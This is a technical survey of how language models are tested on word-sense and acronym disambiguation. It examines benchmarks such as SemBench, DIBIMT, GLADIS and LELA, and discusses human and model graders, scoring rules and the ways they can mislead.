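Starting from a definition helps a strong model somewhat, because the model writes the context that it later has to interpret. It can include enough clues to make the sense obvious, or repeat words from the definition. With the hardest distractors, Qwen3 32B scored 91.3% when it started from definitions and 86.7% when it started from the dictionary's own examples. Llama 2 scored 60.8% with definitions and 66.0% with dictionary examples, perhaps because it wrote poor examples. The default version therefore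 also measures how well a model writes examples, and the version with dictionary examples is closer to ordinary disambiguation.

To validate the test, Zubillaga and colleagues compared how it ranked the 12 models with how Word-in-Context ranked them. The rank correlation, where 1 means identical rankings, was 0.93 in English, 0.77 in Spanish and 0.66 in Basque.

But their Word-in-Context scores came from a very similar procedure. The models defined a word as it was used in each of two sentences, and the same encoder compared the definitions, counting the meanings as the same if the similarity exceeded 0.5. Any encoder bias towards one model's style could therefore affect both rankings. The human labels on Word-in-Context make the comparison partly independent, but they don't remove that bias. The 12 models also range from 4 to 70 billion parameters, so almost any two sensible language tests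 would agree on much of their order. A stronger check would ask the models directly whether the meanings are the same, or have people grade the definitions.

The Basque results are more encouraging than the correlation suggests. Every model scored between 50% and 57% on Basque Word-in-Context, so the ranking that SemBench was supposed to match was mostly noise. On SemBench, Latxa 70B, a version of Llama 3.1 trained further on Basque, scored 73.6% against 65.9% for the original, as one would expect. SemBench may be most useful for languages like Basque, which have few hand-labelled examples. Even 250 items gave a fairly stable ranking in English, and going beyond 500 added little.

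### Finding the sense in a translation

A translation can show which sense of an ambiguous word a model chose, without asking the model to define the word. The first version of *DIBIMT* (Campolungo, Martelli and colleagues, 2022) uses this idea, with translations from English into five languages. The 2025 journal version covers eight: Bulgarian, Chinese, Dutch, German, Italian, Russian, Slovene and Spanish.

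Each item has an English sentence, an ambiguous word, and lists of good and bad translations of that word in each language. For the whiskey sentence, *chupito* is on the Spanish good list and *inyección* is on the bad list. A program converts the words of a model's translation to their dictionary forms and searches both lists for them. It also has rules for phrases and for German verbs that split in two, such as *zurücklegen* (*legte … zurück*).

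The team drew its sentences from WordNet and Wiktionary, and its first lists of translations from BabelNet. It excluded a sentence if a listed correct translation could also translate another sense of the same English word, which should remove cases like *planta* for "plant". Six annotators then checked 948 candidate sentences and kept 667. They rejected almost 60% of the translations BabelNet suggested as correct and added two thirds of the correct translations in the final lists themselves, so BabelNet's unedited lists would evidently have been poor answer keys.

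The benchmark also measures whether systems fall back on common meanings. One of its scores gives each sentence a weight equal to its sense's frequency rank, so a word's ninth most common sense counts nine times as much as its most common one:

weighted accuracy = sum of ranks of good translations ÷ sum of ranks of good and bad translations

GPT-4 fell from 71.1% on ordinary accuracy to 64.4% on this score, and the average for all 22 systems fell from 48.3% to 38.7%. About three quarters of the wrong senses that systems chose were more common than the right one.

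### Translations on neither list

The program labels a translation as a miss if it finds a match on neither list, and as unknown if it finds matches on both. Unknowns make up only about 1% of the total, but misses average 38%. Accuracy leaves out both:

accuracy = good ÷ (good + bad)

A miss can be a correct synonym that nobody thought of, a word the program failed to recognise, an omission, or nonsense. Even an omission may be acceptable if the rest of the sentence conveys the meaning.

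To reduce misses, annotators read unmatched translations from seven systems and added suitable words to the lists. The average miss rate fell from 58% to 38%, and average accuracy rose from 29% to 48%. The annotators had not reviewed GPT-4's translations, but with the same translations and the expanded lists, its miss rate fell from 55% to 25% and its accuracy rose from 49% to 71%.

Good translations rose from about 22% to 53% of all GPT-4's translations, while bad ones stayed at about 22%. Nearly all the newly classified translations were therefore correct. This suggests that many of the remaining misses are also correct and 71% may be an underestimate. But the easiest synonyms were probably added first, so the rest could include more real mistakes.

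The last two columns of the table show how much the misses could affect the score. They give the score if every miss were wrong and if every one were right, calculated from the published averages and ignoring the few unknowns.

| System | Accuracy | Misses | If all misses were wrong | If all misses were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 71.1% | 25.2% | 53% | 78% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69.8% | 36.6% | 44% | 81% |
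| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.3% | 27.9% | 49% | 76% |
| DeepL | 65.7% | 15.3% | 56% | 71% |
| Google Translate | 56.9% | 15.6% | 48% | 64% |

The ranges are wide enough to reverse the order. DeepL would come first if all the misses were wrong, and Gemma 2 would come first if they were all right, though neither extreme is likely. DeepL and Google Translate have fewer misses partly because annotators reviewed their output but not the language models' output. The systems are also old (the GPT-4 translations date from November 2023), so the figures are better evidence about the scoring method than about current translation quality.

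Misses also complicate the comparison between nouns and verbs. Verbs are usually harder to disambiguate, yet average accuracy in this benchmark is 48.8% for verbs and 47.8% for nouns. The program left out 44.7% of verb translations as misses, compared with 32.8% of noun translations. If the verb misses contain more errors, leaving them out could hide a real difference.

Using a language model as the grader removes the need to list every acceptable translation. *VIDA* (2026), which tests English-to-Chinese translation where the meaning depends on an image, gives a language model the source sentence, the translation to be judged, the intended sense and a reference translation. The model marks the translation as correct or incorrect and gives a brief reason. A correct synonym therefore counts only if the model marks it as correct.

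## Written answers graded by people and by models

A knowledgeable reader can accept a correct definition however it is worded, but the scoring formulas cannot. So in 2025, Meconi and colleagues had an expert in word meaning grade what GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B wrote about words in context.

### Define, explain, give examples

The models did three tasks with each word. Given "they needed rugs to cover the bare floors", for example, a model had to write a dictionary-style definition of "floor", explain the word freely, and write three varied sentences that used it with the same meaning. The items came from the revised WordNet test, the rare-sense set 42D and the news set WikiPortal. The paper reports 550 randomly chosen items, but its percentages fit samples of 400, 37 and 100, or 537 in all.

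| Task | What counted as a success | GPT-4o, main test | Llama, main test | GPT-4o, 42D | Llama, 42D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | As good as the WordNet gloss, better, or worse only because it was too specific | 90.25% | 85.0% | 81% | 73% |
| Explanation | Marked "good", not "borderline" or "bad" | 96.0% | 95.75% | 97% | 84% |
| Three examples | All three sentences use the right meaning | 93.25% | 92.75% | 92% | 81% |

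The 42D sample is so small that Llama's shortfall on explanations amounts to five answers.

A second expert marked 100 items independently. Cohen's kappa between the two experts was 0.79 for definitions, 0.80 for explanations and 0.92 for examples. The experts probably disagreed much more often on definitions than on explanations, even though the kappas are nearly the same. If the 100 items had the same mix of marks as GPT-4o's answers on the main test, the experts disagreed on about nine definitions and one or two explanations. Nearly all the explanations were good, so their kappa depends on a few doubtful ones.

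The example sentences are weaker evidence of understanding than their scores suggest, because a model can write them by keeping the frame of the original sentence and changing the topic. For a sentence beginning "One of the reasons American students do so poorly", GPT-4o wrote three sentences that also began "One of the reasons", about a restaurant, traffic and healthy living. The expert noted such copying in a third of GPT-4o's answers on the main test, and without those answers its score would be about 60%. Some failures are equally weak evidence of misunderstanding. When asked to use "thought", GPT-4o wrote sentences with "assumed", "believed" and "suppose", which kept the meaning but left out the word.

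### Better understanding or easier marking?

Meconi and colleagues conclude that models are much more accurate when explaining word senses than when choosing them from a list. GPT-4o scored 96% for its explanations and 82.5% when choosing glosses for 400 items from the same test. But the marking also differed. A model gets no credit for choosing a sense close to the gold one, whereas an explanation may not have to distinguish between the two.

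Experts reviewed GPT-4o's selection errors and separated the serious ones from the borderline ones, which allows a fairer comparison. In the table, strict marking accepts only the gold sense, or a definition at least as good as the gloss. Lenient marking also accepts borderline choices and overly specific definitions.

| Marking | Choosing a gloss | Writing a definition | Explaining freely |
|---|---|---|---|
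| Strict | 82.5% | 79.5% | not available |
| Lenient | 93.75% | 90.25% | 96.0% |

GPT-4o did slightly worse at defining words than at choosing glosses under both kinds of marking. Lenient marking cuts the lead that explanations had over selection from 13.5 points to 2.25. The remaining lead is nine answers in 400, which could easily be chance. If the four borderline explanations also count, it is 13 answers, which is harder to dismiss. The paper doesn't state whether the selection and writing tasks used the same 400 items, so readers can't compare the two tasks word by word from the published figures.

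Part of the remaining difference may be real. When choosing from the list, GPT-4o took "started to cross the street" to mean jumping in surprise, a mistake it probably would not have made in its own written explanation. But writing also causes some failures. For a sentence comparing a teacher to a family doctor, GPT-4o wrote that a teacher plays a critical role in someone's life. The expert marked this as bad because it doesn't say what a teacher is, but it is little evidence that GPT-4o doesn't know what "teacher" means.

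### Two senses of "countries"

An explanation can also hide a wrong choice of sense. One sentence in the selection test, about climate negotiations, includes the words "vulnerable countries have become more aggressive". WordNet has one sense of "country" for a politically organised body of people under a single government, and another for the people who live in a country. Meconi and colleagues report that GPT-4o chose the wrong sense, a type of error they class as serious, but their paper gives the intended meaning as the people in the main text and as the political body in the tables.

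Suppose a model instead explained that "countries" here means nations at particular risk from climate change. Most graders would probably call that explanation good whichever sense was the gold label, because "nations" has the same two meanings.

A fair comparison would use the same items and the same marking rule for both formats. One possible rule is to show a grader the sentence, the written answer and all the WordNet glosses, but not the gold label. The grader ticks every gloss that the answer fits, and the score follows from the ticks:

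credit = 1 ÷ number of glosses ticked, if the gold sense is among them; otherwise 0

The explanation of "countries" would earn half a point. A model that guessed between the same two glosses in a selection test would also average half a point, so a vague answer would bring no advantage. If the distinction doesn't matter for a benchmark's purpose, its makers can merge the two senses and give full credit in both formats.

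SemBench, by Zubillaga and colleagues, is a simpler version of this idea, with only one rival sense per item and an encoder as the grader. Meconi and colleagues released their human markings for checking, so other researchers could regrade the same answers under a stricter rule.

### Judging unaided and matching to a reference

Expert marking is too slow for comparing dozens of models, so many researchers use a language model as the grader. An unaided judge sees only the question and the response, and has to work out whether the response is right. In answer matching, the grader also gets a reference answer and only has to compare the response with it. For example, an unaided judge has to interpret the whiskey sentence correctly to mark "a measure of liquor" as a definition of "shot", while a matcher can compare that definition with the reference answer, "a small drink of spirits".

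Chandak and colleagues measured how much the reference helps. They had Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, answer the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems whose answers a rule-based program can check. The team treated the program's verdicts as the ground truth and measured how well other ways of evaluating the model agreed with those verdicts, using a statistic called Scott's pi.

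Pi corrects for chance agreement as Cohen's kappa does, but calculates it from the average of the two graders' acceptance rates. Suppose one grader accepts 50% of the answers, and the other accepts those plus another 20% of the total. They agree on 80% of the answers and accept 60% on average, so chance agreement is 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%, and pi is about 0.58. Kappa would be 0.60, the same as if both had accepted half the answers and agreed on 80%. A grader that is too lenient therefore lowers pi slightly more than kappa.

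| Method of evaluation | Scott's pi with the ground truth |
|---|---|
| Multiple choice, taking the option the model rates most probable as a continuation | 0.07 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Judging each option true or false separately | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as an unaided judge | 0.72 |
| Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters as a matcher | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as a matcher | 0.98 |

DeepSeek-V3 graded both with and without a reference, so the difference between its two results shows the effect of the reference. A model with 1.7 billion parameters graded much better with a reference than DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion, did without one.

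The 0.26 for multiple choice came mostly from problems where Qwen2.5-7B picked the right option but got the written answer wrong, not from a program misreading the chosen letters. Such cases made up 85% of the disagreements. Judging each option separately produced an accuracy of about 50%, close to the 52% from matching, but pi was only 0.43, so two methods can give a model similar average scores while disagreeing about which problems it solved.

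### Exams that people graded

No program can check answers in ordinary language this way, so two of the researchers graded them by hand. They marked about 800 responses from four models on each of two exams, MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, the second of which has 198 difficult science questions. The larger matchers, from the DeepSeek and Llama families, agreed with a human grader about as well as the two people agreed with each other. Qwen3 with four billion parameters agreed almost as well. Models that judged without a reference answer did worse, mainly because they accepted wrong answers. Such mistakes made up over 80% of the errors by DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's o4-mini when judging this way.

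*Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), which examines how much prompt wording affects scores, also supports matching. Three students provided 10,800 labels for answers from several models and prompt templates, and their majority verdicts agreed strongly with those of a model that compared the answers with the ground truth.

Written answers also changed how models ranked. Chandak and colleagues compared 17 models, all from 2025 or earlier. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku rose when written answers replaced multiple choice, while Gemma 3 27B fell on MMLU-Pro and Llama 4 Scout fell on GPQA-Diamond. The rankings stayed much the same with three different matchers, so the changes came from the answer format rather than the choice of matcher. Scores on GPQA-Diamond dropped by more than 20 points, and the best model reached only 60%.

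Matching cost no more than multiple choice because models wrote longer replies when they saw the options. They often solved the problem first and then went through the choices, and generating the extra text cost more than running a matcher.

### Why word senses are harder to match

The human-graded results cover only questions that have one correct answer and make sense without the options. Chandak and colleagues used a model to reduce MMLU-Pro from 12,000 questions to 5,500. They then drew 800 of these and kept the 493 that both graders thought were specific enough and had only one correct answer. The filtering removed many questions on law, psychology and history.

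Many ambiguity items would fail the same filter, either because the question is too vague, as with "club", or because the context supports two readings, as in the unfinished story about Alice and Jeremy's "date". A benchmark could supply several reference answers for such items, as Chandak and colleagues suggest for questions with more than one solution, but its makers would then have to decide in advance which readings are acceptable.

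Their instructions for the human graders would also need to change for ambiguous words. When a response was more or less detailed than the reference, graders were to accept it only if it included everything in the reference. This rule makes sense for science questions, but for the word "shot" it would allow "a small drink of spirits or an injection", which includes the reference but leaves the ambiguity unresolved. The team did not test whether models could get credit from a matcher by giving vague or multiple answers.

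For some items, deciding whether two definitions mean the same thing is as hard as the original question. In a sentence about legal challenges to "the law", the WordNet gloss is a legal document setting forth rules for a particular activity, but GPT-4o defined the word as a system of rules that institutions create and enforce to regulate behaviour. Meconi and colleagues call this a gross hallucination, which is harsh, since GPT-4o gave an ordinary meaning of "law", though not the one used in the sentence. A matcher that checked only for general similarity could easily accept GPT-4o's definition.

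A grader could also be too strict. If it separates meanings as finely as the models in the study by Zhou and colleagues, it might reject "a sports club" when the reference is "an organised group".

Matching also depends on the gold label being right. The lexEN reviewers corrected the gloss for "study". With the old gloss, even a perfect matcher would have marked a correct definition as wrong, while a judge working without the gloss might have accepted it.

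Showing the grader all the glosses, as in the rule for "countries", would help with neighbouring senses, but the grader would then need to be good at disambiguation. The best current models probably are. GPT-5.5 scored 95.6% on SenseBench, and there is similar evidence for pronouns. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, Hartmann (2026) had 73 people and more than 40 model configurations decide whether "they" was singular or plural in 174 examples from Reddit. The best model, Kimi K3, scored 94.5%, compared with 86.2% for the people's majority vote. Only one person scored higher than Kimi K3, with 95.7%.

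An error rate of about 5% is low enough to detect large differences between models, but it is several times the gap between the leading models on SenseBench, so it could easily change their order. Hartmann also found that people's reasoning about the uses they disagreed on exposed inconsistencies in the annotation categories. Grading only by models could miss such problems.

### Checking model graders on definitions

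The most relevant validation is from Ide, Nohejl and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automated Lexicography*, a study of Japanese dictionary definitions. A model receives a word without a sentence and has to define all its common senses. A grader then compares the result with reference definitions that a professional lexicographer has reviewed. It gives four percentages:

- precision, the share of the model's definitions that describe a sense in the reference
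- recall, the share of the reference senses that the model covers
- sense specificity, the share of definitions left after merging those that overlap
- guideline compliance, the share of definitions that follow the style rules

The grader doesn't have to pair the definitions one to one, because dictionaries divide words differently.

To test the graders, the team had people score GPT-4o's definitions of 96 words. It measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two graders rank the words identically and −1 if their rankings are opposite. The last column gives the best result from any version of BLEU or BERTScore.

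| Criterion | Between people | GPT-5.5 and people | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and people | Best reference metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.577 | 0.674 | 0.556 | 0.329 |
| Precision | 0.533 | 0.563 | 0.483 | 0.160 |
| Recall | 0.465 | 0.539 | 0.256 | 0.190 |
| Sense specificity | 0.532 | 0.468 | 0.468 | 0.269 |
| Guideline compliance | 0.838 | 0.919 | 0.919 | 0.203 |

Overall, GPT-5.5 agreed with the three human graders better than they agreed with each other. This can happen when one grader's scores fall between those of people who disagree. GPT-5.5's average score was 87.0, against 87.1 to 89.0 for the three people, so it was not unusually generous. The reference metrics did far worse on every criterion, although they were not designed to measure the four criteria separately.

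GPT-5.5 fell below the human level only on sense specificity, the criterion closest to disambiguation. For this criterion, the grader has to identify, for example, that "an empty space in an object or a surface" and "a small opening for passing a needle" describe the same sense of the Japanese word for "hole". The shortfall is small for a sample of 96 words and may be due to chance. But GPT-5.5's high overall agreement comes largely from checking style rules, so it does not measure how well the grader separates senses.

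The validation also used unusually clean data. Ide and colleagues removed four words with faulty references and left out the one annotator of the four whose scores agreed least with the others'. Agreement is likely to be lower when grading against unrevised WordNet labels.

A cheaper model can be good enough to grade replies when the judgement is simpler. *Simplifications are Absolutists* (Ellinger, Anschütz and Groh, 2025) asked five models to define words with several meanings, such as "bat", without giving a sentence for context. GPT-4o mini then recorded whether each reply gave one meaning or several, and whether it mentioned other meanings or asked for context. One of the researchers labelled 450 replies by hand. GPT-4o mini matched 93.3% of these labels on the first question (kappa 0.86) and 86.4% on the second (kappa 0.71).

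That is accurate enough to support the study's main result: the share of GPT-4o mini's replies that either covered all the meanings or acknowledged others fell from 78% to 1% when the prompt asked for an explanation suitable for a five-year-old. But the grading is too inaccurate to rank GPT-4o mini against Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 79% with the ordinary prompt. Counting meanings is also easier than deciding whether a definition fits a particular sentence.

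### Which people, and which answers

How well a model's grades agree with human grades depends on which people do the grading. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one model's scores for 1,600 news summaries with those of three experts and five crowdworkers. The correlation averaged 0.55 with the experts and 0.04 with the crowdworkers. Each crowdworker's scores correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the other four, so the crowdworkers were not scoring at random. The experts' scores predicted the crowdworkers' scores no better than the model's did.

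Training may not explain the whole gap, because the experts, unlike the other group, could see one another's first scores before a second round. Both groups scored summaries, but the same caution applies to a grader of definitions validated against specialists in word meaning. High agreement with specialists doesn't show that ordinary readers would accept the same answers, which matters if the benchmark is for a dictionary or chatbot that ordinary readers will use.

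Graders may favour longer answers, a tendency called verbosity bias. *Autorubric* (2026), a framework for grading answers against lists of criteria, has no specific correction for it. Narayanan found that the model's scores varied modestly with the length of the summaries. Differences between the systems that wrote the summaries explained 39.5% of the variation in scores before a correction for length and 36.9% after it.

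Free explanations of words may be more exposed to this bias because they can be very long. WordNet defines one sense of "rope" as "a strong line", while GPT-4o's explanation of the word in a sentence about bell-ringers is more than 80 words long, most of them about the bells and the ringers. Cutting such explanations to their first sentence and grading them again would test this directly, since the meaning of the word would stay the same.

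*Autorubric* also reports that model graders' scores cluster at the ends of rating scales. This is less of a problem for the percentages in the Japanese study because they come from counting definitions, not from an overall impression. The team checked 60 of GPT-5.5's scores by hand, and all of them followed from its written assessments.

A grader may also favour answers that resemble its own. Chandak and colleagues call this a significant problem for unaided judges but saw no sign of it in their matchers. The Japanese results also show no consistent preference. GPT-5.5 gave its own definitions a higher average than Claude Sonnet 4.6's when neither model had seen examples (90.5 against 89.0), but rated Claude's higher when both had seen them (93.5 against 91.7). People didn't grade these definitions, so it is unclear whether the averages reflect their quality.

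Mistakes that several models share are harder to detect. In one lexEN item, for example, GPT-5.5, Gemini and Claude all chose the same wrong sense of "negotiation". If one of these models wrote a definition based on that sense, another would probably accept it when judging without a reference gloss. Asking the same grader several times is unlikely to help, and *Autorubric* found little evidence that repeated votes correct errors systematically. A matcher given the lexicographers' gloss would at least have the right sense to compare the answer with.

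## Acronyms and their expansions

An acronym in a given sentence usually has only one right expansion, so written answers should be easier to mark than definitions, which can be correct in many forms. Writers also often spell out their acronyms, so test makers can get gold labels with little effort. A test maker can find a text that defines an acronym, hide the long form, collect rival expansions from a dictionary and ask a model which one fits.

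### Taking gold labels from the text

*What Does This Acronym Mean?* (Pouran Ben Veyseh, Dernoncourt and colleagues, 2020) introduces SciAD, a test built from 6,786 scientific papers. A program looked for sentences containing a mostly capitalised word and a run of words whose opening letters could form it. Three crowdworkers then marked the acronyms and expansions in each of the 17,506 sentences it found. The researchers compiled these into a dictionary and dropped every acronym with only one expansion, which left 732 acronyms with an average of 3.1 expansions each.

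To get more items, the team assumed that an acronym keeps the same meaning throughout a paper. If a paper defines RF as "random forest", all other sentences with RF in that paper get the same gold label. Most of the 62,441 items therefore come from sentences that don't contain the definition, so it didn't have to be hidden. One such sentence contains the phrase "the optimal splitting node of RF in our regression model". The word "node" suggests random forests, which combine many decision trees. The team's system predicted "regression functions" instead, probably because of the word "regression".

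Human labelling made the test much more ambiguous. A rule-based program found only 538 ambiguous acronyms in the same papers, with an average of 1.8 expansions each. Such rules can miss a definition like "genetic algorithms come into picture, denoted by GA", where the long form is too far from the acronym.

Anyone building an acronym dictionary also has to decide which long forms mean the same thing. Pouran Ben Veyseh and colleagues merged two forms if their edit distance, the number of letters or spaces to add, remove or change to turn one into the other, was below a threshold. This works for "random forest" and "random forests", which are one edit apart. But "hypertension" and "hypotension", which have different meanings, are only two edits apart, while "random forest" and its synonym "random decision forest" are nine apart. A graduate student therefore checked the merged dictionary.

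Hospital notes seldom define their acronyms, so people have to label them by hand, as they did for the Clinical Abbreviation Sense Inventory (CASI) in 2012. *Embedding-Based Acronym Disambiguation Supported by Large Language Models in German Clinical Narratives* (Kugic, Schulz and Kreuzthaler, 2025) reports that one specialised system has reached 99% accuracy on CASI. But *PLACID* (Aithal, Kotz and Mitchell, 2026) describes the data behind that result, which cover 75 abbreviations with 348 senses, as highly imbalanced. A system could therefore get many of the items right by favouring the common senses.

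### From three candidates to two hundred

*GLADIS* (Chen, Varoquaux and Suchanek, 2023) combined SciAD's sentences with a far larger dictionary of about 1.5 million acronyms and 6.4 million long forms. It added a general test set, whose sentences link to Wikipedia articles, and a biomedical one from research abstracts. An acronym in these tests has an average of 200 candidate long forms, so a random guess is rarely right.

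*LELA* (Haffoudhi, Suchanek and Holzenberger, 2026) uses GLADIS to test a method that needs no training on acronyms. The table compares the accuracy of this method, a popularity baseline and AcroBERT, a small model that Chen and colleagues trained on sentences containing acronyms. The popularity baseline always picks an acronym's most common expansion, much as the most-frequent-sense baseline picks a word's most common meaning.

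| Method | General | Scientific | Biomedical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popularity | 53.2% | 12.3% | 54.0% |
| AcroBERT, no training on the test's domain | 72.0% | 27.4% | 61.4% |
| AcroBERT, fine-tuned | 76.1% | 27.6% | 69.2% |
| LELA with Qwen3-4B | 73.8% | 37.7% | 54.3% |
| LELA with Magistral Small | 78.9% | 46.9% | 61.0% |
| LELA with Qwen3-30B | 80.1% | 45.5% | 61.5% |

LELA beats the fine-tuned AcroBERT by about 19 points on scientific text and by a few points on general text, but loses to it on biomedical text. The table covers only fairly small open language models, so the scores don't show what the best models of late 2026 can do.

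### How much context each set requires

A program that ignores the sentence around an acronym gets more than half the items right on general and biomedical text, but only about one in eight on scientific text, where a model therefore needs more information from the context.

The subject of a paper may be enough to show which expansion of an acronym is meant. In general web text, CNN may most often mean the television network, but in a machine-learning paper it almost always means "convolutional neural network". Choosing the most common expansion across all fields would then give the wrong answer, but a model that recognised the field could get it right without reading the sentence closely.

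Judging by figures from Aithal and colleagues, this matters a great deal on the biomedical set. They examined 6,299 of its items and found that the acronym had something other than its most common meaning within the set in only 613. A program that always chose the most common meaning would score 90%, compared with 54% when popularity is taken from the large dictionary. (The 90% is somewhat generous, because an acronym that occurs only once always has its most common meaning.) The items contain 1,103 different acronyms and 1,323 expansions, so most acronyms probably never appear with a second meaning. A model that had only learned what biomedical writers usually mean by each acronym would do very well.

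The same count for the scientific set would show whether its sentences require closer reading. SciAD's original results leave this unclear. Always choosing the most frequent expansion earned an F1 of 57.3 there, compared with 96.1 for people, but with about three candidates per acronym instead of 200. The F1 is also macro-averaged, which lowers the score of a program that never chooses the rarer expansions. If an acronym has one meaning in 90 sentences and another in 10, a program that always chooses the more common one is right 90% of the time, but its average recall over the two expansions is only 50%.

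### Losing the answer before the choice

LELA works in three stages. It first looks up every long form of the acronym in the GLADIS dictionary. A model called a reranker then reads the sentence with one candidate at a time and judges whether the candidate fits:

score = probability of "yes" ÷ (probability of "yes" + probability of "no")

A larger language model receives the ten highest-scoring candidates together and reasons about which is right. It does this ten times, and its most frequent choice becomes the answer.

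The final comparison is essential. Without it, the reranker's favourite candidate was right for 44.2% of general items and 22.6% of biomedical items, which is worse than popularity alone. But the larger model can't choose an expansion that the reranker has already removed. Haffoudhi and colleagues counted how often this happened on scientific text with Magistral Small:

| Stage | Items with the right expansion |
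|---|---|
| All test items | 14,066 |
| Right expansion among the top ten | 8,894 |
| Right expansion chosen | 6,593 |

The reranker left the answer off the shortlist for 5,172 items, and the larger model chose wrongly on another 2,301, so nearly 70% of the errors came from the reranker. When the shortlist included the answer, the larger model was right 74% of the time, compared with 46.9% overall. Its accuracy would probably be lower than 74% if every shortlist included the answer, because the items for which the reranker kept the answer are likely to be easier. On general text, the shortlist included the answer for 90.5% of items, and slightly more than half the errors were wrong choices by the larger model.

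A better reranker would help, but specialist text remains difficult. In *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* (2026), a fine-tuned reranker with four billion parameters kept the right expansion in its top ten for 83.7% of biomedical items, and one with 0.6 billion did so for 62.0%. A model choosing from these shortlists can't score higher than that. Training the choosing model on names from Wikipedia raised the smallest model's score from 10.7% to 26.7%, but the best of the trained four-billion-parameter models did no better than LELA with the untrained Qwen3-4B. The paper attributes this to biomedical acronyms requiring specialist knowledge that training on Wikipedia doesn't provide.

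Skipping the shortlist might also work. Acronym expansions are short, so 200 of them fit easily into a prompt. On another test, which had 64 candidates per name, Magistral Small did as well with all of them as with the best ten, but the smaller models did worse with the full list. Haffoudhi and colleagues don't report this comparison for acronyms.

### One acronym under four scoring rules

The sentence about the "splitting node of RF" shows how the scoring rule changes what counts as a mistake. Suppose the gold label is "random forest". The list of four contains "random forest", "regression function", "radio frequency" and "random field", and the list of 200 adds many others. For the last row of the table, suppose a medical sentence uses RF to mean "rheumatoid factor", an antibody, and neither list includes that expansion.

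| What the model has in mind | Choice among 4 | Choice among 200 | Exact string match | Match by meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Random forest" | Right | Right, if a shortlist doesn't remove it | Right | Right |
| "Random forests", a spelling variant | Right, because only the singular is listed | Wrong if both forms are listed and the model picks the plural | Wrong | Right |
| "Recursive forest", a plausible invention | Not available, so the model may pick the right option after all | Not available, but more rivals may tempt it | Wrong | Wrong |
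| "Rheumatoid factor", correct but missing from the dictionary | No right option | No right option | Right, if the gold label comes from the text | Right |

A short list makes the task easier because it rules out both spelling variants and invented expansions. A long list can be unfair if it contains several forms of one expansion and only one counts as correct. The LELA results don't separate such cases from real mistakes. Matching by meaning gives the most sensible result in every row, provided the grader compares the answer with the gold label, as in answer matching. A grader without the label might accept "recursive forest" because it sounds like a tree-based method.

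Word overlap is a poor compromise between exact match and match by meaning. If the correct expansion is "random forest", the plural "random forests" and the invented "recursive forest" each share one of their two words with it, so both have a ROUGE-L of 2 × 1 ÷ (2 + 2), or 0.5. Some versions of the metric strip word endings first, which would raise the plural's score to 1 but leave the invented expansion at 0.5.

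### Writing the expansion without a list

Aithal and colleagues used these overlap scores to test small models that can run on a laptop, because a hospital could use them without sending patient records to an outside company. Their text came from the biomedical part of GLADIS, which consists of research abstracts, not clinical notes. In one experiment, four general-purpose models had to find and expand the acronym in each of 2,026 sentences.

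| Model | Acronym found | Mean ROUGE-L of the expansion |
|---|---|---|
| Apple's on-device model | 0.988 | 0.596 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.945 | 0.588 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.930 | 0.608 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.892 | 0.655 |

The paper's summary contrasts 99% accuracy at finding acronyms with 66% at expanding them, but the two figures come from different models and were scored differently. Finding an acronym required an exact match, whereas the expansion score averages partial credit, so Mistral's 0.655 doesn't mean that it expanded 65.5% of the acronyms correctly. Depending on the model, 591 to 886 of the 2,026 expansions scored 0.3 or less, so roughly 30% to 45% had little in common with the reference.

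Finding the acronyms was also very easy. The researchers had selected sentences with exactly one word made up of two or more capital letters, so a search for capitals would have found nearly all the acronyms.

They then tried models with extra medical training and got an expansion score of about 0.81. They describe this as a pipeline in which a general model finds the acronym and a medical model expands it, but in the experiment they gave the medical models the correct acronym, so the 0.81 doesn't include errors in finding it. They also used a larger set of 6,299 items and told the models to understand the context. The rise from 0.66 to 0.81 therefore has several possible causes. Medical training seems to be one, because the medical models also did substantially better than the general ones when both were given the acronym.

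Some sentences may not contain enough information for anyone to expand the acronym. In one item, emergency staff check cardiac devices faster "as compared to SP". The medical model MedGemma responded that SP might be another department or type of staff, but that it was hard to tell. "Standard practice" would fit, but so would other phrases, and the whole abstract might make the meaning clear. Aithal and colleagues reasonably present the response as an example of careful reasoning, but an overlap score gives no credit for recognising that the context is insufficient.

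Kugic and colleagues had GPT-4 expand the acronyms AP, HT and VA in 500 extracts from Austrian hospital notes. Two experts judged each expansion correct or incorrect, and their agreement had a kappa above 0.9. GPT-4 was right 65% of the time, whereas the same approach had reached 98% on part of CASI, which is in English.

Language may explain some of this large difference, but the German test also covered only three acronyms, chosen for their ambiguity, and gave the model about 100 characters of abbreviated notes as context. CASI has been public since 2012, so GPT-4 might have seen it in training. The German study also tested a method that chose among known expansions by comparing the extract with machine-written examples. It scored 69%, which was not significantly better, so limiting the answers to a list did not solve the problem.

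### When no listed expansion is right

That method could also find only the meanings on its fixed list. In Austrian notes, HT can mean *Herzton* (heart sound), but in "5-HT receptor" it stands for hydroxytryptamine, which was not on the list. No test item used that meaning, so the omission did not affect the score.

Each item in a 2025 competition on documents from SNCF, the French national railway, lists between 2 and 13 possible expansions of an acronym. EP, for example, can stand for *embranchement particulier* (a private siding), *enquête publique* (a public inquiry) or *eaux pluviales* (rainwater). The competition deliberately included items with no correct expansion, which make up 68 of the 492 training items (13.8%). The model has to mark every option as true or false, so it can reject them all.

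Hribach, Mechhour and colleagues (2025), in *DACE For Railway Acronym Disambiguation*, won with an F1 of 0.907, against 0.881 for the runner-up. Their system gave several Claude and Gemini models a railway glossary and, for familiar acronyms, similar examples from the training set, then combined the models' votes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.857 with a single type of prompt and 0.894 when the system switched to a stricter prompt for unfamiliar acronyms with similar options. Voting raised the score to 0.907.

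The team compiled its glossary of railway jargon partly from public glossaries and open SNCF documents, so many of the expansions were available online and models may already have learned them. The published comparisons don't include a version without the glossary, so they don't show how much it contributed. There is also no separate score for the items with no correct option, so it is unclear how well the system recognised them.

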